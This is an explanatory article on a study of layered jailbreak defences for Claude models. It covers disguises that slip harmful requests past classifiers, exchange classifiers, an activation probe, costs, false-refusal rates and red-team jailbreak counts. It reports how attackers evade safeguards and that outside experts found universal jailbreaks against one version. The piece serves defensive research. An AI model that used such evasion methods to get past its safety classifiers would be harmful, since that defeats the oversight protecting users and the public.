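Here a defense did push attackers to new methods, but the disguises that get requests past the classifiers also worsen the answers attackers receive. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in plain text, but 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a cleverer disguise might reduce accuracy less.

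The researchers then replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. Scattered pieces often become recognizable once the model starts to assemble them. The model therefore does some of the decoding for the defender, just as a program does for virus scanners that wait for it to unpack itself.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old system, so the next version put a smaller classifier in front of it. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because the small classifier passed suspicious exchanges to the large one instead of refusing them. It passed on about 10% of traffic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also runs a fast filter first, but that filter detects dangerous topics, not jailbreaks.

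In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's own activations:

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability of harm. The model has to calculate the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe adds about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need 8 billion.

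A probe that reacted to single tokens would block many harmless answers, so the researchers train it on averages over 16 tokens. They also give the most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, because a harmful answer can begin harmlessly. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier scores it too, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is more accurate than either alone.

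The table compares the four versions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| System | Cost relative to the first row | Ordinary queries refused | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 |
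| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | None in the main test |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | None |

The added cost fell sharply. If the baseline matches the 2025 system, the final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, during which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. It would have refused one query in 2,000, or 0.05%. Some of those refusals were presumably justified, so the rate of false refusals was lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38%, but they measured the older design at 0.073% on real traffic, so the improvement is much smaller than that comparison suggests. Rates this low are also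 easier to reach on a subject few ordinary users ask about. They don't show how often a system would refuse ordinary queries if it covered every subject on which a model should refuse.

Even with 198,000 attempts, the evidence on security is limited. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The comparison with the two-classifier system is weaker, because at its rate the expected number is only 1.7 and one or none would occur about half the time.

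Testers also found no universal jailbreak for that system in its main test. Expert attackers outside the paid program later found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. Nobody found one for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts, but the published results don't rule out that equally determined experts would.
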